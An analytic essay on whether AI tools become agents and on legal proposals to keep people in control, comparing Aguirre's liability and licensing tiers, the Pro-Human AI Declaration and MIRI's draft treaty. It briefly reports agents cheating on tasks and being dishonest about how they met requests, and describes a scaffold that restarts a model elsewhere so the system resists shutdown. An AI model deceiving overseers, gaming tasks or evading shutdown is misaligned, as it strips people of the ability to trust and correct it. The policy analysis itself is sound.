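In April 2023, Ben West's *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* asked readers of an online forum who had been right in 2012. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because single systems could do far more things than the tool camp had predicted but were "extremely non-agentic". Testers had needed to coax GPT-4 through tasks that called for only rudimentary agency. Another participant disagreed, because the models had learned to predict people, who are agents. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought the field was clearly heading for agents. He said he would be proved wrong if, in five years, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to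 take long series of actions without people or to learn as they went, even though nobody had coordinated to prevent agents.

In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a parallel discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant already thought Gwern was winning the argument, because companies were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could for the economic value. Another observed that these agents would be less alien than the older theory implied. A robot run by a language model and told to fill a cauldron would probably fill it, stop when asked and not flood the workshop, because it had learned from human text what such requests mean. This helps explain why companies could sell agents before anyone had found a formal way to specify a limited task. However, the cheating that Gray Swan measured in 2026 shows that an agent can understand a request and still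 be dishonest about how it met it.

Addison's description was fair in 2023. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train models on longer tasks, put them in scaffolds, and gave them access to browsers, code and accounts. In March 2025, Aguirre still listed planning among the abilities that lagged, but noted that companies were informally calling 2025 the "year of the agent". By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI could translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It had also found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted repairs for them without human direction. Kokotajlo's test has come out in his favour more than a year before its deadline.

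Work at that speed is hard for people to check. One person would have to read more than 35,000 lines a day to get through all 500,000 in two weeks. Unless a large team shares the reading, automated tests and other models have to do much of the checking. People can still be in charge of such a project, but they control the instructions and the final decision rather than each line.

### Reasons to keep people in charge

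Some researchers expect people to stay in charge as AI grows more capable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is a tool people can and should remain in control of, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word isn't meant to play down AI's importance. They distinguish inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, which all proceed at different speeds, and they expect transformative effects to take decades. They also treat highly consequential tasks separately, because where errors could do serious harm, firms and regulators have good reason to move slowly and keep a person responsible. They describe a future in which controlling AI makes up more and more of people's work.

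A programmer who sets an agent's task and approves the result fits that description well, so the same facts support both sides. The two views are also partly compatible. Suppose a human check costs $10 and catches one harmful mistake in every 1,000 actions. The check pays for itself if such a mistake costs more than $10,000 on average, so a firm would drop it for grocery orders and keep it for surgery. If the agent becomes ten times more reliable, the check pays for itself only when a mistake costs more than $100,000. People therefore keep control longest where errors are most expensive, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but they check fewer kinds of tasks as agents improve, as Gwern expects.

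A firm making this calculation counts only the losses it has to pay for. It may drop a check that society would want to keep if an agent's mistakes mostly harm strangers, or if the worst mistake is so rare that no firm has yet suffered it.

Genewein and colleagues see strong pressure toward autonomy. As AI takes over more intellectual work, the tasks that still need people become economic bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them too. Competition between countries adds to this pressure. Countries that adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger tend to gain influence over those that refuse, whatever the effect on human welfare, and if one country regulates alone, development may move elsewhere.

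They don't think the outcome is settled, and they accept that very capable AI might turn out to be a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. A large, visible accident or a credible near miss could change public opinion and the law enough to make further steps commercially impossible. Societies have often learned to regulate dangerous technologies this way, but it works only if people can notice the accident and recover from it.

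### Writing the restriction into law

If the incentives favour agents, governments could change the incentives or prohibit the most dangerous systems. Aguirre proposes both. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) states principles that a broad political coalition supports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would stop development of stronger general AI but still allow narrow systems.

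| Proposal | What it favours or exempts | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Systems that are weak, narrow or passive | National agencies and accredited auditors |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | "Trustworthy and controllable AI tools", with no definition | Independent overseers, not named |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Small training runs, approved exceptions and research on specific applications | An international technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors |

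#### Aguirre's liability and licences

Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were at fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Firms would then have to consider many of the losses that they can now leave others to bear.

A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system lacks one of the three properties. In Aguirre's terms, a weak system performs below human experts at its intended tasks. A narrow one is designed and trained for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. A passive one can do very little by itself, "even under modest modification", without direct human involvement. The developer would set out the evidence in a safety case for an agency or auditor to approve. Licensing would also depend on these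 properties. A system strong in two of them would need registration before training and independent audits before release, while one strong in all three would need approval before training. Aguirre adds that an expert virology system might belong in a stricter tier even if it were narrow and passive.

The phrase about modification is meant to cover systems that people could easily turn into agents, but it is hard to apply. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it perform tasks with many steps, and he gives GPT-4 as an example of a system that is not. Yet the Voyager scaffold had already made GPT-4 pursue long projects in Minecraft. A regulator who took scaffolds into account would have to treat almost every capable chatbot as potentially autonomous, and the exemption for passive general systems would cover very little. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be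 hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to have little ability to plan ahead, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do.

As a backstop, Aguirre would cap the computation used to train a system at 10^27 operations and the rate at which it runs at 10^20 operations per second. The count includes every model that contributed to an output, so a company could not avoid the caps by dividing the work among many services. But by his rough conversion, the running limit corresponds to about 100,000 of the H100 chips that were common in 2025, so an agent that shops or writes software for one customer would never come near it. The count also stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input, which gives companies a reason to describe routine edits as significant.

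#### The coalition's principles

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* appeared on March 4, 2026. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes a coalition of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. In a poll of 1,004 likely US voters published with the declaration, 80% preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10% preferred fast and lightly regulated AI.

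The declaration would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. It would require off-switches for powerful systems and forbid designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before development if it isn't obvious that people can control them.

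These principles would not stop a tool from becoming an agent. The declaration says that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and Gwern predicts that they will choose to delegate. The declaration's ban on dangerous designs also applies most clearly to a system that one company builds. A user could take a model with an off-switch and write a scaffold that restarts the work on another computer whenever the model stops. The combined system would resist shutdown even though nobody had designed the model to do so. A law based on the declaration would have to specify whether the model's developer, the scaffold's author or the user was responsible.

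#### Exemptions in a treaty

MIRI's draft treaty regulates AI mainly by the amount of computation used in training, because nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do. Countries would have to report any training run above 10^22 operations and ban new ones above 10^24, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. The international body could make exceptions, even above the ban, for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Under MIRI's *Summary* (2026), US and Chinese inspectors on site would also have to approve monitored runs, and either country could veto an exception. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead require a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council.

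Many narrow systems would need no exception. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 operations to train. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of that, or around 10^20, which is far below the level at which monitoring starts. The thresholds therefore separate existing scientific tools from large general models quite well, but they do not cover a small model that designs toxins.

The separate rule for research is harder to apply. It would leave work on applications such as drug discovery or robotics for specific tasks unrestricted if that work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". That condition depends on what the research leads to, which may be unclear in advance. If some narrow skills are easier to learn after broad training, as Michaud and colleagues found in their artificial task, a medical company might have an honest reason to want a broad model. Inspectors could examine the company's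 code and data, but they would still have to judge how much breadth medicine requires.

The training limits would not apply to a scaffold, because it changes no weights. The draft explicitly excludes prompting from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Its notes propose restricting research on better ways to run models, which might cover new kinds of scaffold, but people could go on using familiar ones. They would also have strong models to use in them. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models above the new limit in mid-2025 and thought it infeasible to stop people using those with published weights.

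The drafters accept that detecting the training of a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. They considered this tolerable in August 2025 because existing systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that such monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if AI kept improving before an agreement took effect. As AI does more of the research that produces new AI, a treaty would have to supervise both how people train these systems and how they use them.

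Governments could also apply rules to the actions themselves. A bank could require a person's approval for any payment above a certain sum, and a laboratory could require it for DNA orders. Such rules would apply whichever model or scaffold made the request, and whether or not the system counts as a tool. They would rely on a person reading each request, so they would also need to limit how many requests one person may approve in a day.
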